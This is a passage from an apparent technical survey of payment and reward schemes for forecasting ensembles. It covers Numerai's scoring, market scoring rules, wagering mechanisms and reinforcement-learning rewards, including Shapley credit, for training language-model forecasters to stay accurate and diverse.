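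More accurate models had higher contributions on average. But accuracy did little to help predict a model's contribution once Numerai accounted for other measures, such as how much the model predicted beyond what the fund's standard data explained.

*Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only* reports that many Numerai participants with large stakes chose to be paid only for accuracy rather than for contribution, while their models persistently made the portfolio worse. These participants lost little, so their weight in the Meta Model hardly fell. Numerai announced that it would pay only for contribution, arguing that its own benchmark models already correlated well with the results.

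From January 2024, Numerai paid for a mixture of the two scores, 0.5 times accuracy plus 2 times contribution. It went back to the simpler contribution score because that score was more stable than the portfolio-based one and participants could calculate it themselves. For rounds that opened from November 6, 2026, Numerai's *Staking* lists multipliers of 8 for accuracy and 32 for contribution, with both scores calculated after certain common patterns are removed from the predictions. Accuracy is a correlation and contribution is a covariance, so they are on different scales and the multipliers do not show each score's share of total pay.

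If some pay still depends on accuracy, participants can earn something by copying the Meta Model, which is easy because Numerai publishes the model's predictions. But if pay depended only on contribution, participants could earn nothing for predictions that the fund still needed. If the fund weighted every model ideally, the Meta Model's errors would be uncorrelated with every submission, as in the population of reformers, and every contribution would be zero.

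Numerai says its performance was most stable when it paid participants for their contribution. This is encouraging because participants can see the combined forecast and still have a reason to depart from it. But the fund has also changed its prediction targets and portfolio settings over the years and has not published a controlled comparison, so the stability could have other causes.

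## Prediction markets and wagers

Numerai has to work out what each submission added afterwards, while a market scoring rule measures this as forecasts come in. Forecasters take turns changing one shared forecast, and each is rewarded for how much its change improves the score. In a wagering mechanism, each model submits a separate forecast with a stake that determines both its possible winnings and its weight in the combined forecast. Under both schemes, a model can have nothing to gain from repeating the others' forecasts, although one version of the wagering rule rewards it for doing so.

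### Paying for the change in the forecast

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, starts from a weakness in each of two older methods. A proper scoring rule gets honest forecasts from individuals but does not bring them together into one forecast, and an ordinary betting market needs someone to take the other side of each bet. Under a market scoring rule, the operator posts a starting forecast. Each forecaster sees the standing forecast, can replace it, and later receives

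score of its own forecast − score of the forecast it replaced

Seeing other models' answers is part of the design, and the operator uses the last forecast instead of an average.

Suppose the standing forecast is 0.5 and the operator uses the log score. A model that moves it to 0.7 receives ln(0.7/0.5) = +0.34 if the event happens and ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.51 if it doesn't. If the model believes 0.7, it expects 0.7 × 0.34 − 0.3 × 0.51, or about +0.08. No other report has a higher expected payment, because the model can't change the score it has to subtract. The next model has separate evidence of the same strength and moves the forecast to 0.84, and a third copies it:

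| Move | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it doesn't | Payment the model expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 → 0.70 | +0.34 | −0.51 | +0.08 |
| 0.70 → 0.84 | +0.18 | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| 0.84 → 0.84 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | +0.52 | −1.14 | |

The total payout depends only on the starting forecast, the last forecast and the outcome, because each score in between is added once and subtracted once. If the starting forecast is 0.5, the operator pays at most ln 2, or about 0.69, per question, however many models take part. If each model were paid its own log score instead, the third model would have earned as much as the second by repeating the second's forecast.

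The copy also doesn't harm the group's forecast, whereas a simple average would have counted the same evidence again. But the rule doesn't make searching for new evidence any more worthwhile than a plain proper score does. A late forecaster still earns only as much as its signal improves the forecast, which is a small amount, so a search that takes a lot of effort may not be worth it. Unlike under a plain proper score, though, a model that skips the search earns nothing.

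Using the last forecast reduces accuracy when models disagree about the same evidence. Suppose two models forecast 0.5 and 0.9, neither updates on the other's forecast, and the true probability is 0.7. The market ends at whichever forecast came last, with an expected Brier score of 0.25, while their average would have scored 0.21. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (2020) describes a result by Chakraborty and Das that reduces this problem. Risk-averse traders stop moving the price before it reaches their own beliefs, so the final price combines the opinions of several traders.

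The best evidence on how Hanson's log rule performs comes from human forecasters. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) used data from a four-year US government forecasting tournament. In a randomized experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, markets that used the rule were more accurate than markets where forecasters traded directly with each other. The advantage was clearest on questions with few traders, which is encouraging for an ensemble of ten models.

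The log-rule markets only tied with polls. Poll participants received accuracy scores and worked in teams that shared information, and their forecasts were combined statistically. Under both systems, a small group of forecasters with strong records beat a crowd about three times as large, and this advantage was much bigger than any difference between markets and polls. Because the two systems differed in rewards, teamwork and how forecasts were combined, the comparison can't isolate the effect of rewarding improvements. It does suggest that choosing good forecasters matters more than choosing between these two systems.

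### Waiting and bluffing

A model that trades only once does best by reporting its true belief. If it can trade again, it may gain by withholding evidence or by misleading the models that trade in between. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) shows that this danger depends on how the traders' evidence is related.

Suppose model A trades before and after model B. In one case, each has a signal about the event that is right 70% of the time, and the signals' errors are independent. In another, an event happens only if two independent conditions both hold, each with a probability of 50%, and each model knows about one condition. The expected payments to A, using the log score, are:

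| Evidence | A reveals it before B trades | A waits until B has revealed its own |
|---|---|---|
| Two 70% signals about the same event | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Two conditions that must both hold | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The 70% signals are substitutes, meaning that each is worth less once the other is known, so A should trade at once. The conditions are complements, meaning that knowing one holds is worth more to a model that already knows about the other, so A should wait. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) proves that this pattern holds in general for two traders.

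*Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves that with more traders, if the evidence is complementary in a strong enough sense, each trader reveals nothing until the trader whose last turn comes just before its own has finished trading. The last price can still contain all the evidence, but an operator who needs a forecast earlier won't have all of it.

Bluffing means trading against one's own evidence to mislead others. It is a poor strategy when signals are substitutes. If A has a "yes" signal but moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.3, and B believes the move, A can correct the forecast on its second turn, but A's total expected payment is 0.03, compared with 0.08 for honest trading. Chen and colleagues prove that honest trading is the only equilibrium when signals are independent given the outcome.

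With complements, a successful bluff can be very profitable. Suppose that forecasts must stay between 0.01 and 0.99, and A learns that its condition fails, so the event can't happen. A earns 0.28 by honestly moving the forecast from 0.25 to 0.01. If it instead moves the forecast to 0.5, as though its condition held, it loses 0.41. But half the time B's condition holds, and a trusting B then moves the forecast to 0.99. A then earns 4.60 by moving it down to 0.01, so the bluff nets about 1.9 on average. A less trusting B would discount A's moves, including the honest ones, so the market would also lose evidence.

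Chen and colleagues also find that when signals are independent of each other, like the two conditions, and trading has no fixed end, no equilibrium reveals all the evidence within a finite number of trades. They propose shrinking later payments so that traders earn less by waiting. Under this rule, the gap between the price and the forecast that all the evidence supports shrinks exponentially. Giving each model a single turn is simpler and works as long as the models don't share their winnings. If they do, one model can lose money on a bluff so that another can profit from it.

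Models have an incentive to be the first to trade on evidence they all share. If ten models all put the probability at 0.7 for the same reasons, the first to trade earns 0.08 and the other nine earn nothing. An operator who wants to judge the models by their earnings would therefore need to vary the order in which they trade. Payments also can't supply evidence that none of the models has. In Begin and colleagues' market of identical copies, forty copies were no more accurate than one.

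### Two meanings of market pay

Mann and Helbing seem to disagree with Wang and colleagues about whether prediction markets cause herding, but the two teams were describing different payments. Mann and Helbing likened a market to sharing a pot among everyone who is right, and in their model this drew most agents to the same few factors. Wang and colleagues likened markets to the reformers' payoff, which kept their groups diverse.

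If forecasters share a pot and nine have already given the correct answer, a tenth that copies it still receives a tenth of the pot, which reduces the share of the other nine. Under a market scoring rule, the tenth forecaster would receive nothing. An ordinary exchange is closer to the scoring rule, because a trader that buys a contract at a price equal to the event's true probability expects no profit.

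The link between the scoring rule and the reformers' payoff is clearest with squared error. If a forecaster moves the standing forecast p by an amount d, and y is the outcome, its payment is

(p − y)² − (p + d − y)² = 2d(y − p) − d²

For small moves the last term hardly matters, which leaves the size of the move times the group's error. This has the same form as the reformers' payoff, own opinion × (outcome − group's prediction). It also matches the formula for marginal contribution, except that the mover changes the group's forecast by the full amount d instead of d/N. So Mann and Helbing's warning applies to contests that divide a fixed prize among those who were correct, and it gives no reason to expect herding under Hanson's rule.

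### Can language models trade their way to the right answer?

A market scoring rule works only if traders can infer evidence from price changes. Galanis (2026) tested this in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, using three AI traders and a log-score market. A typical question was whether a company's profits would exceed a target, and the answer depended on whether its sales had passed 1 million in each of three countries. Each trader received part of the sales information, and the three together always had enough to be certain of the answer.

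In the puzzle that Galanis calls "Hard", three traders each see one of three signals, and the event happens only if all three signals are yes. In this case, they all are. The first trader should set the price at 0.25, the chance that the other two signals are also yes. The second trader can tell from that price that the first signal was yes, and should raise the price to 0.5. The third should raise it to 1.

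The "Very Hard" puzzle requires the traders to learn from a price that stays the same. The event happens only if exactly two of the three signals are yes, and each trader sees the other two traders' signals but not its own. All three signals are yes. The first two traders should both leave the price at 0.5. If the last trader's signal had been no, the second trader would have worked out the answer and moved the price to 1. The last trader can therefore infer that its own signal is yes and should lower the price to 0.

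The main experiment, in January 2026, ran 1,772 markets with twelve teams built from eight models. In April, Galanis ran another 576 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the strongest models available. The table compares the median January price with the average forecast of three perfect reasoners working separately. Its last column shows how often the final price came within 0.1 of the truth.

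| Puzzle | Probability of the right answer: average of separate forecasts | Probability of the right answer: median market, January | Close to the truth: four strongest January teams → April teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (at least two yes) | 0.75 | Almost 1 | 66% → 81% |
| Medium (all three yes; the last trader sees a no) | 0.83 | Almost 1 | 87% → 100% |
| Hard (all three yes) | 0.25 | 0.73 | 44% → 51% |
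| Very Hard (exactly two yes) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 22% → 17% |

The typical market did much better than an average could on three of the four puzzles, because traders who see a price can combine evidence in a way that averaging can't. But some markets became confident in the wrong answer, which raised the mean squared error in January to 0.266, when averaging the separate forecasts would have given 0.226. The April markets, which used stronger models, reduced the error to 0.149, giving trading an overall advantage.

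They did not solve the Very Hard puzzle more often. The share of markets on that puzzle that were confidently wrong fell from 30% across all the January teams to 10%, while the share that ended near 0.5 rose from 38% to 66%. Models released since April may do better. The puzzle also demands more than most forecasting questions, few of which require a trader to learn from a price that didn't move.

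Letting traders post public comments had no measurable effect on accuracy, nor did running more rounds or telling the models to plan ahead. The comments suggest that the models planned poorly. A trader loses nothing by revealing its signal after its last trade, yet the first two traders were not noticeably more open at that point. Instead, traders revealed their signals more often in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the three rounds in which a market could end, even when their own market had more rounds left. Poor planning may make strategic delay less of a problem with these models than theory predicts. Galanis did not compare market pay with any other kind of pay, so the results can't show that the payment itself improved the forecasts.

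### What a stake reveals

An operator can use the size of a model's bet to judge how sure the model is, and models vary their bets even when the money isn't real. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had three models predict whether six other models would answer 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. The three models only made predictions in one condition, while in the other they also bet between 1 and 100,000 units of a made-up currency on each prediction, at even odds.

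The predictions were right 81.5% of the time with betting and 79.1% without it. With nine runs in each condition, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). Over the four rounds, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points with betting and 3 without it, but the betting runs started about 4 points lower.

Bet size was more informative. Bets of up to 1,000 units were right 74% of the time, and 168 of the 170 bets of 40,000 or more were right. Some of this may reflect heavy betting on the models that were almost always correct. Even odds are also a crude way to get models to reveal their confidence, since a model that wants the highest expected winnings should bet on anything it thinks more likely than not, and has to choose between bets only because its funds are limited. The models didn't see each other's predictions, so the experiment didn't test whether they would copy one another.

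### Stakes as weights

Wagering mechanisms tie the stake to a proper score. In the weighted-score mechanism of Nicolas Lambert and colleagues, a forecaster receives

its stake × (its own score − the stake-weighted average of everyone's scores)

Suppose three models report 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the event happens, and each model's score is 1 minus its Brier penalty. With stakes of 1 each, their payments are −0.073, −0.003 and +0.077. The payments always add up to zero. If the model that reported 0.9 had staked 2, its payment would have been +0.115, and the stake-weighted forecast would have been 0.78 instead of 0.73.

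Luo and colleagues point out two problems with using this for language models. A model's best stake is zero if it expects to do worse than the average and the maximum allowed if it expects to do better, so the operator learns little from the stake about how much weight the model deserves. Honest reporting can also stop being a model's best strategy when it learns from the others. Its own score is part of the average, so its payment depends on its share of the total stake, and the others' stakes may hold evidence about the outcome.

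Their alternative, called WALLA, pays

stake × (own score − baseline − c × stake)

where the baseline depends only on the other models and c is a constant that the operator chooses. If a model expects to beat the baseline by A, it expects a payment of A × stake − c × stake². This is highest when the stake is A/(2c), so the best stake is proportional to the expected advantage. If A is zero or negative, the best stake is zero and the model has no weight in the combined forecast. With the score used here and c = 0.5, the operator never loses more than 0.5 on a question, however many models take part.

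WALLA has two versions, which treat copying differently. One uses the score of the other models' combined forecast as its baseline. If that forecast is m and a model assigns a probability of q, the model's expected advantage is (q − m)². With c = 0.5 and a combined forecast of 0.6, a model that assigns 0.9 should stake 0.09, and one that assigns 0.7 should stake 0.01. A model that copies the combined forecast has no expected advantage and should stake nothing.

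The other version sets the baseline at the average of the others' scores, which lets a model profit without risk by copying the average of their forecasts. If two forecasts are 0.5 and 0.9, the ambiguity decomposition implies that their average, 0.7, always scores 0.04 better than the two do on average. A model that reports 0.7 should therefore stake 0.04, which earns it a small, certain profit and gives the copy weight in the combined forecast.

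An operator whose models can read each other's forecasts should therefore score the combined forecast. Oddly, under that version a model can gain when a rival improves. If a model's own estimate is 0.6 and its two rivals report 0.3 and 0.9 with equal stakes, the rivals' combined forecast is also 0.6 and the model has no advantage. If the rival at 0.3 moves to 0.6, the combined forecast rises to 0.75 and the model's expected advantage is 0.02. In both versions, as under relative pay, a model could still gain by misleading others that read its report before they answer.

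A model's stake also depends on its advantage over the other models rather than on how much it contributes to the ensemble. In the earlier example of forecasts of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, the model at 0.5 contributed the most but had a worse expected Brier score than the others' combined forecast. A model that learned from many such questions that it was at a disadvantage would stop staking, and the ensemble would lose the correction it provided. WALLA removes copies from the combined forecast, but it doesn't protect a model that is useful mainly because its errors are different.

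### How well stakes replace central weighting

Luo and colleagues tested WALLA with four small open models. They left the models unchanged and gave each one a small extra network that set its stake from the model's internal state. They trained each network only on its own model's payments. For comparison, the last column shows a central system that learned its weights from all the models' internal states. The stake results are for the version of WALLA that averages the other models' scores, but the alternative version performed similarly on these tests.

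| Test | Simple average | Stakes | Central weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research questions, four copies, one sees the relevant abstract | 71.7% right | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| The same questions, four different models, one sees the abstract | 76.5% right | 82.1% | 84.8% |
| General knowledge, four different models | 85.2% right | 86.8% | 87.1% |
| Artificial forecasting questions, four copies, one sees the evidence (error, lower is better) | 0.256 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
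| The same forecasting questions, twelve copies | 0.487 | 0.126 | 0.018 |

The error in the last two rows is the relative entropy between the combined forecast and the correct probability. WALLA beat the simple average in every row and came close to central weighting in most. With twelve copies it was far behind central weighting, so the paper's summary that WALLA matches central methods overstates its performance in large groups where only one member has evidence.

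The forecasting questions also show why a stake can be a better weight than a model's apparent confidence. The evidence often moved the correct forecast towards even odds, so the informed copy appeared less confident than the uninformed ones. Weighting the four copies by confidence gave an error of 0.614, much worse than the simple average. Weighting by stake favoured the informed copy most, because it had learned from its payments that it did better when it had the evidence.

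These tests cover the case where one model has a private signal and the group has to find it. They don't cover herding, since no model saw another's forecast before answering, or dishonesty, since training changed only the stakes.

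## Using these payoffs to train language models

A developer can use a payoff to train the forecaster itself as well as its stakes. Training on a payoff is very different from describing it in a prompt.

A prompt that promises a prize for the best forecast describes a reward without giving one. The model responds as its earlier training made likely, and its weights stay the same whether it wins or loses. The promise can still affect behaviour, as when Todasco's models varied their bets of made-up currency, but this only shows how a model reacts to a description of an incentive.

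Training uses the reward to change the model's weights, making high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The model doesn't have to know the reward scheme or reason about it. With enough training, it may end up giving the answer a strategic forecaster would have chosen, but real training runs are short and can only reinforce answers the model happens to produce. The best reports worked out so far for each scheme therefore show the direction in which the reward pushes a model, but the model may stop well short of them.

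### How a score changes a forecaster

In group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets a score. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean score. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.3, and a model's four sampled forecasts are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. With minus the Brier score as the reward, the advantages are:

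| Sampled forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Expected advantage | Expected advantage after dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.195 | +0.105 | +0.015 | +0.25 |
| 0.3 (each) | −0.045 | +0.055 | +0.025 | +0.23 |
| 0.6 | +0.285 | −0.215 | −0.065 | −0.71 |

If the event happens, training reinforces the 0.6 forecast, the worst of the four. The model learns to prefer 0.3 only after training on many similar questions.

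Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, and the last column shows why this matters. In this example, the scores are more spread out when the event happens, so the division gives that rarer outcome less weight, and a forecast of 0.2 ranks above the true probability. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, avoid this by using Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division. They also drop the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, because it would trade accuracy for similarity to that model.

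Subtracting the group mean leaves the true probability as the best report, because with eight samples the advantage is seven eighths of the relative payment described earlier (a forecaster's own score minus the average of the others). But this report is the same for every sample, so successful training brings a model's samples closer together.

### Training on proper scores

Turtel and colleagues trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 yes/no questions about news events and tested it on another 965. The model saw summaries of news articles published before a cutoff date, and the events resolved 7 to 90 days later. The researchers repeated the training with five proper scoring rules as the reward and kept the other settings the same. Each run had 200 steps of 32 questions, slightly less than one pass through the training set, with eight forecasts sampled per question.

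Two of the rewards were the log and Brier scores. A third, the spherical score, is the probability p given to the actual outcome, divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The last two were "beta" scores, which can give more weight to errors in a chosen part of the probability scale. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasises those near 0.5.

The researchers also used a statistical model to split each improvement in the Brier score into three parts. Bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low overall, information is how well the forecasts follow the outcomes, and noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcomes. The last three columns give each part's contribution to the improvement as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score, and a negative number means that part got worse.

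| Training reward | Brier score, single forecasts | Brier score, median of five | From less bias | From more information | From less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1861 | 0.1788 | | | |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.1627 | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.1610 | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.1648 | 6.4% | 2.2% | −0.4% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.1645 | 6.6% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
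| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.1701 | 3.7% | 3.7% | −1.6% |

All five rewards improved the forecasts. For comparison, always answering 28.5%, the share of test events that happened, would have scored 0.204. With four of the rewards, most of the estimated gain came from correcting bias. The trained models gave low probabilities more often than the untrained one did. Correcting shared bias helps an ensemble without lowering its error correlation, because that correlation doesn't measure shared bias.

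The log and Brier rewards led to almost the same accuracy, but the log reward removed more noise while the Brier reward added more information. An operator who averages many forecasts should prefer the Brier reward, because averaging removes much of the noise anyway.

Turtel and colleagues trained three models with each of these two rewards to check the result. The Brier scores of the three Brier-trained models ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider spread than the gap between the two rewards, so neither reward clearly produced more accurate forecasts. The difference in information and noise persisted. They trained only one model with each of the other three rewards. Average answer length also varied, from about 360 tokens with the spherical reward to about 2,700 with Beta(8,8), so some of the differences may come from how much the models reasoned.

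Training also reduced the benefit of asking the same model several times. Taking the median of five forecasts improved the untrained model's Brier score by 0.0073, but the trained models' scores by only 0.0026 to 0.0038. The samples had probably become more alike, as Begin and colleagues found after preference optimization. Training was still worthwhile, because a single forecast from any of the trained models was more accurate on average than the untrained model's median of five.

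Turtel and colleagues suggest that an ensemble could combine models trained with different rewards, since their errors contain different amounts of bias and noise, but they did not test this. Two models can differ in this way and still be wrong about the same events, so the difference doesn't show whether their errors are correlated. The forecasts from this study would be enough for a first check of that correlation.

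### Paying for the best of several samples

When someone can check an answer, as in mathematics or programming, a developer may care only whether at least one of several attempts is right. Pass@k measures this as the share of problems solved within k attempts. Rewarding each attempt separately can raise accuracy on a single attempt, but can also lead the model to stop trying alternatives.

*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin et al., 2025) instead rewards groups of k attempts. Each group receives the score of its best member, and every attempt in the group shares the credit. A wrong attempt therefore does not lower the group's score if another attempt in the group succeeds.

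If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The gain from a small increase in p is proportional to k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 4, this factor is 2.9 when p = 0.1 but only 0.004 when p = 0.9, so the reward has almost no effect on problems the model usually solves. Under ordinary training, the gain is the same for every p.

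In tests by Chen and colleagues, this reward kept raising pass@k without lowering single-attempt accuracy. It also prevented the usual drop in the randomness of the model's output. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) likewise reports that rewarding the best of a set preserves diversity. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) finds that some earlier formulas for this reward overstated the advantages, and gives a correction.

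*The Best of N Worlds* (2025) extends the method to graded scores, which are closer to forecast scores than right-or-wrong marks are. It also shows that ordinary training doesn't always reduce useful diversity. Such training lowered the best score among 128 attempts on one set of programming problems, but not on another.

This reward would be harmful for probability forecasts. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and a model makes four forecasts. If it reports 0.7 each time, its best forecast has an expected Brier penalty of 0.21. If it instead tosses a coin each time and reports 0 or 1, its best forecast is perfect unless all four are wrong, which happens one time in 16. The expected penalty of the best forecast is then only 0.0625, although the forecasts contain no evidence. Their average would have an expected penalty of 0.31. A mathematician can check four answers and keep the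 right one, but an operator can't tell which forecast is best until the event resolves. Rewarding the best of several forecasts creates a winner-take-all contest within one model, which pushes reports toward 0 and 1 for the same reason that other such contests do.

### Paying for agreement with the majority

Outcomes can take months to arrive, so a developer may want to reward a forecaster without using them. One method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), has a model answer a question many times and rewards the answers that match the most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that on a single question, this kind of reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

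Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, measured the effect on diversity. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics contest, without giving it the answers. Then they tested it on the same problems and on the 2025 ones:

| Training reward | 2024 problems: one attempt → any of 16 | 2025 problems: one attempt → any of 16 |
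|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% → 32.4% | 5.5% → 30.0% |
| Agreement with the majority | 16.7% → 16.7% | 4.6% → 18.5% |
| Agreement plus novelty | 20.6% → 40.9% | 17.1% → 42.0% |

After training on agreement, the model was more accurate on a single attempt, but more attempts no longer helped. It solved no more of the 2024 problems in 16 attempts than in one.

The last row uses a reward that Zhou and colleagues designed to prevent this collapse. An answer that matches the majority earns between 0.5 and 1, and any other valid answer earns between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, answers earn more if their reasoning differs from the others'. Since the ranges don't overlap, a forecaster can never earn more by departing from the majority answer, which avoids the main danger of a disagreement bonus. But part of the improvement came from other changes to the training method. The bonus also rewards different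 reasoning rather than different evidence, so a forecaster could earn it by rewording the same argument.

The collapse depended on the training set. When Zhou and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-8B, on a bigger and more varied set of problems, the majority reward raised its score on the 2025 contest from 8.2% to 15.6% with one attempt per problem, and from 30.8% to 35.9% when any of 16 attempts could be correct. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers an explanation. Each training step combines many questions, so errors from wrong majorities can partly cancel out, and the reward often achieves most of the gain that correct labels would give.

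This cancellation works only if the majorities are wrong in unrelated ways. Forecasters with a shared bias would err in the same direction on question after question. Spiro's three models, for example, tended to give probabilities that were too high. Training such forecasters to agree would reinforce the bias and remove the differences that might have revealed it. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes majority training as a race between the leading answers that favours whichever one the model was already most likely to give. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes a remedy that gives more weight in the vote to answers that a tool has verified, but no tool can verify a forecast before the event.

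### Team rewards and individual credit

A team reward uses real outcomes and favours forecasts that correct the average, but each member learns from it very slowly. In the Discord example, nine models put the probability at 0.30 and the tenth has evidence for 0.33. Suppose the tenth samples two forecasts, 0.30 and 0.60. A reward for its own Brier score favours the 0.30 by 0.072 on average. Because the 0.60 would move the ensemble's average to 0.33, a reward for the ensemble's score favours it, but by only 0.0009.

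Random variation in the outcome easily hides such a small difference. On independent questions like this one, it would take about 60 questions for the average difference to be two standard errors from zero with the individual reward, and about 3,900 with the team reward. Even this assumes that the other nine forecasts stay fixed. If all ten models resample at the same time and vary equally, about nine tenths of the resulting variation in the team's score comes from the other nine models.

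In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) study this noise in a system where several agents answer, a router picks one answer, and only that one is scored. They prove that subtracting a baseline from the team reward doesn't change the average training update, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the agent's own answer. The group's score without the agent is one such baseline. Rewarding an agent for its marginal contribution therefore trains it in the same direction, on average, as a team reward, but can be much less noisy.

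Winner-take-all, which rewards only the agent that the router picks, is biased. Suppose the router picks the first of two agents 80% of the time and both are right. The first agent earns 0.8 on average, although the group would have done equally well without it. Training then teaches the agent to get picked, and the bias equals the reward it takes from the other agent.

In experiments on school mathematics problems with copies of a small Llama model, the contribution signal had 41% as much noise as the team reward in three-agent teams and 9% as much in nine-agent teams. Three-agent teams learned about equally well from either signal. In nine-agent teams, agents trained on their contribution beat matched agents trained on the team reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At one of the higher learning rates, performance collapsed in four of ten agents trained on the team reward and in none of those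 trained on their contribution.

The contribution signal also beat winner-take-all in 21 of 30 comparisons, but the difference was not statistically significant. The router picked agents at random, regardless of their answers, which removed the bias of winner-take-all. The experiment therefore compares how noisy the two reward signals are, not the behaviour they encourage.

Shapley credit has been more clearly useful when a group's result depends on its best member. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *ShapE-GRPO*, trained the model Qwen3-8B to offer several suggestions at once, with the best one setting the reward for the whole set. If three suggestions score 5, 4 and 3, a shared reward gives each of them 5. Their Shapley values are 2.5, 1.5 and 1, which add up to 5. In the table, "best only" means that the top suggestion in each set gets all the credit. Higher is better throughout:

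| Task | Untrained | Shared reward | Best only | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising papers (score from 0 to 1) | 0.654 | 0.658 | 0.642 | 0.672 |
| Suggesting code (share of problems solved) | 0.398 | 0.465 | 0.418 | 0.510 |
| Recommending films, viewing history known (rating out of 5) | 2.872 | 3.710 | 3.550 | 4.141 |
| Recommending films, no history (rating out of 5) | 3.395 | 3.627 | 2.497 | 3.821 |

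When suggestions are either right or wrong, Shapley credit splits the reward equally among the right ones, just as the shared pot does in Mann and Helbing's model. This result doesn't apply directly to an average of forecasts, because a bad forecast moves the average, while a bad suggestion does no harm to a set that contains a good one. For an average, Shapley values can also give more credit to accurate but redundant members than to one that corrects them, as in the earlier example of forecasts of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5.

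### Own success, team reward and Shapley credit compared

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared all three rewards on a task where wrong answers do harm the group. Agents searched software documentation for contradictions that the researchers had planted, and the group's answer was the combined list of its members' reports. All agents were copies of Qwen3.5-4B with the same weights, trained for 40 steps in groups of four. The table shows their results on new documentation. Recall is the share of planted contradictions that the group found, precision is the share of its reports that were correct, and F1 combines the two.

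| Training reward | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 33.3% | 10.5% |
| Own success | 5.5% | 12.2% | 7.7% |
| Team reward | 8.3% | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| Shapley credit | 9.2% | 58.4% | 15.9% |

Rewarding agents for their own success more than doubled their F1 scores when they worked alone but made the group perform worse than before training. This is the clearest case in language models of the split between individual and group accuracy also seen among the earnings forecasters on Estimize.

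The scoring rule explains part of the fall in precision. An extra report raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of being right is more than half of the current F1. At an F1 of 10%, a report with a 6% chance of being right is worth making. Shapley credit assigns the penalty for a wrong report to the agent that made it, whereas a team reward spreads the penalty over all the agents.

Shapley credit also reduces what an agent earns by copying. If two agents report the same correct finding, worth 0.25, each earns 0.25 under own success but only 0.125 under Shapley credit. This reduces the incentive for a behavior He and colleagues had noticed, in which agents who shared a message board converged on whatever someone had posted first.

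The gain was smaller in larger groups. When eight of the trained agents worked together, Shapley credit raised precision from 33.9% to 49.7% but F1 only from 19.5% to 20.1%. The reward also combined Shapley credit with some of the team reward, and passed part of an agent's credit to the agents whose messages it had cited. In a related test, Shapley shares produced a similar gain without the credit for citations.

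How much a copier earns depends on how the operator calculates the group's result without a member. He and colleagues removed a member's reports and left everyone else's unchanged, so the copier kept half the credit. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, argue that duplicated work should earn almost nothing. In their proposed method, which they have not tested, the remaining agents answer again after one is removed. An agent that can only repeat a colleague's finding would then have nothing to report without that colleague and would earn zero. Rerunning the group takes more computation, but of the two methods, only this one lets the operator distinguish a copier from an agent that found the same thing independently.

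*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) reports a gain from a simpler way of assigning credit in teams that answer questions by searching the web. One agent plans the work and others carry it out. Besides the team reward, each worker receives the team's result minus the result with that worker's part masked. The method, SHARP, averaged 32.6 on four sets of questions, compared with 30.8 for the best earlier team method tested. After training, only 13% of the workers' contributions helped and 4% did harm, so the other 83% made no difference and earned no individual credit. Votes that are rarely pivotal have the same problem, and averaging probabilities would largely avoid it.

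### Training several forecasters together

No published experiment seems to have trained several language models together to forecast events under different reward schemes and compared how correlated their errors were. The studies of team and Shapley rewards measured accuracy on other tasks, and Turtel and colleagues trained each forecaster alone. Aitchison and colleagues selected a diverse team from existing models and call for forecasting systems that optimise accuracy and diversity together.

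The closest experiment is in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), which trained several copies of one model on mathematics problems. The copies started identical but learned from different parts of the data and received separate updates. Their answers quickly diverged, and combining them became more useful. Larger ensembles added little for a fixed number of samples, so the paper recommends just two copies.

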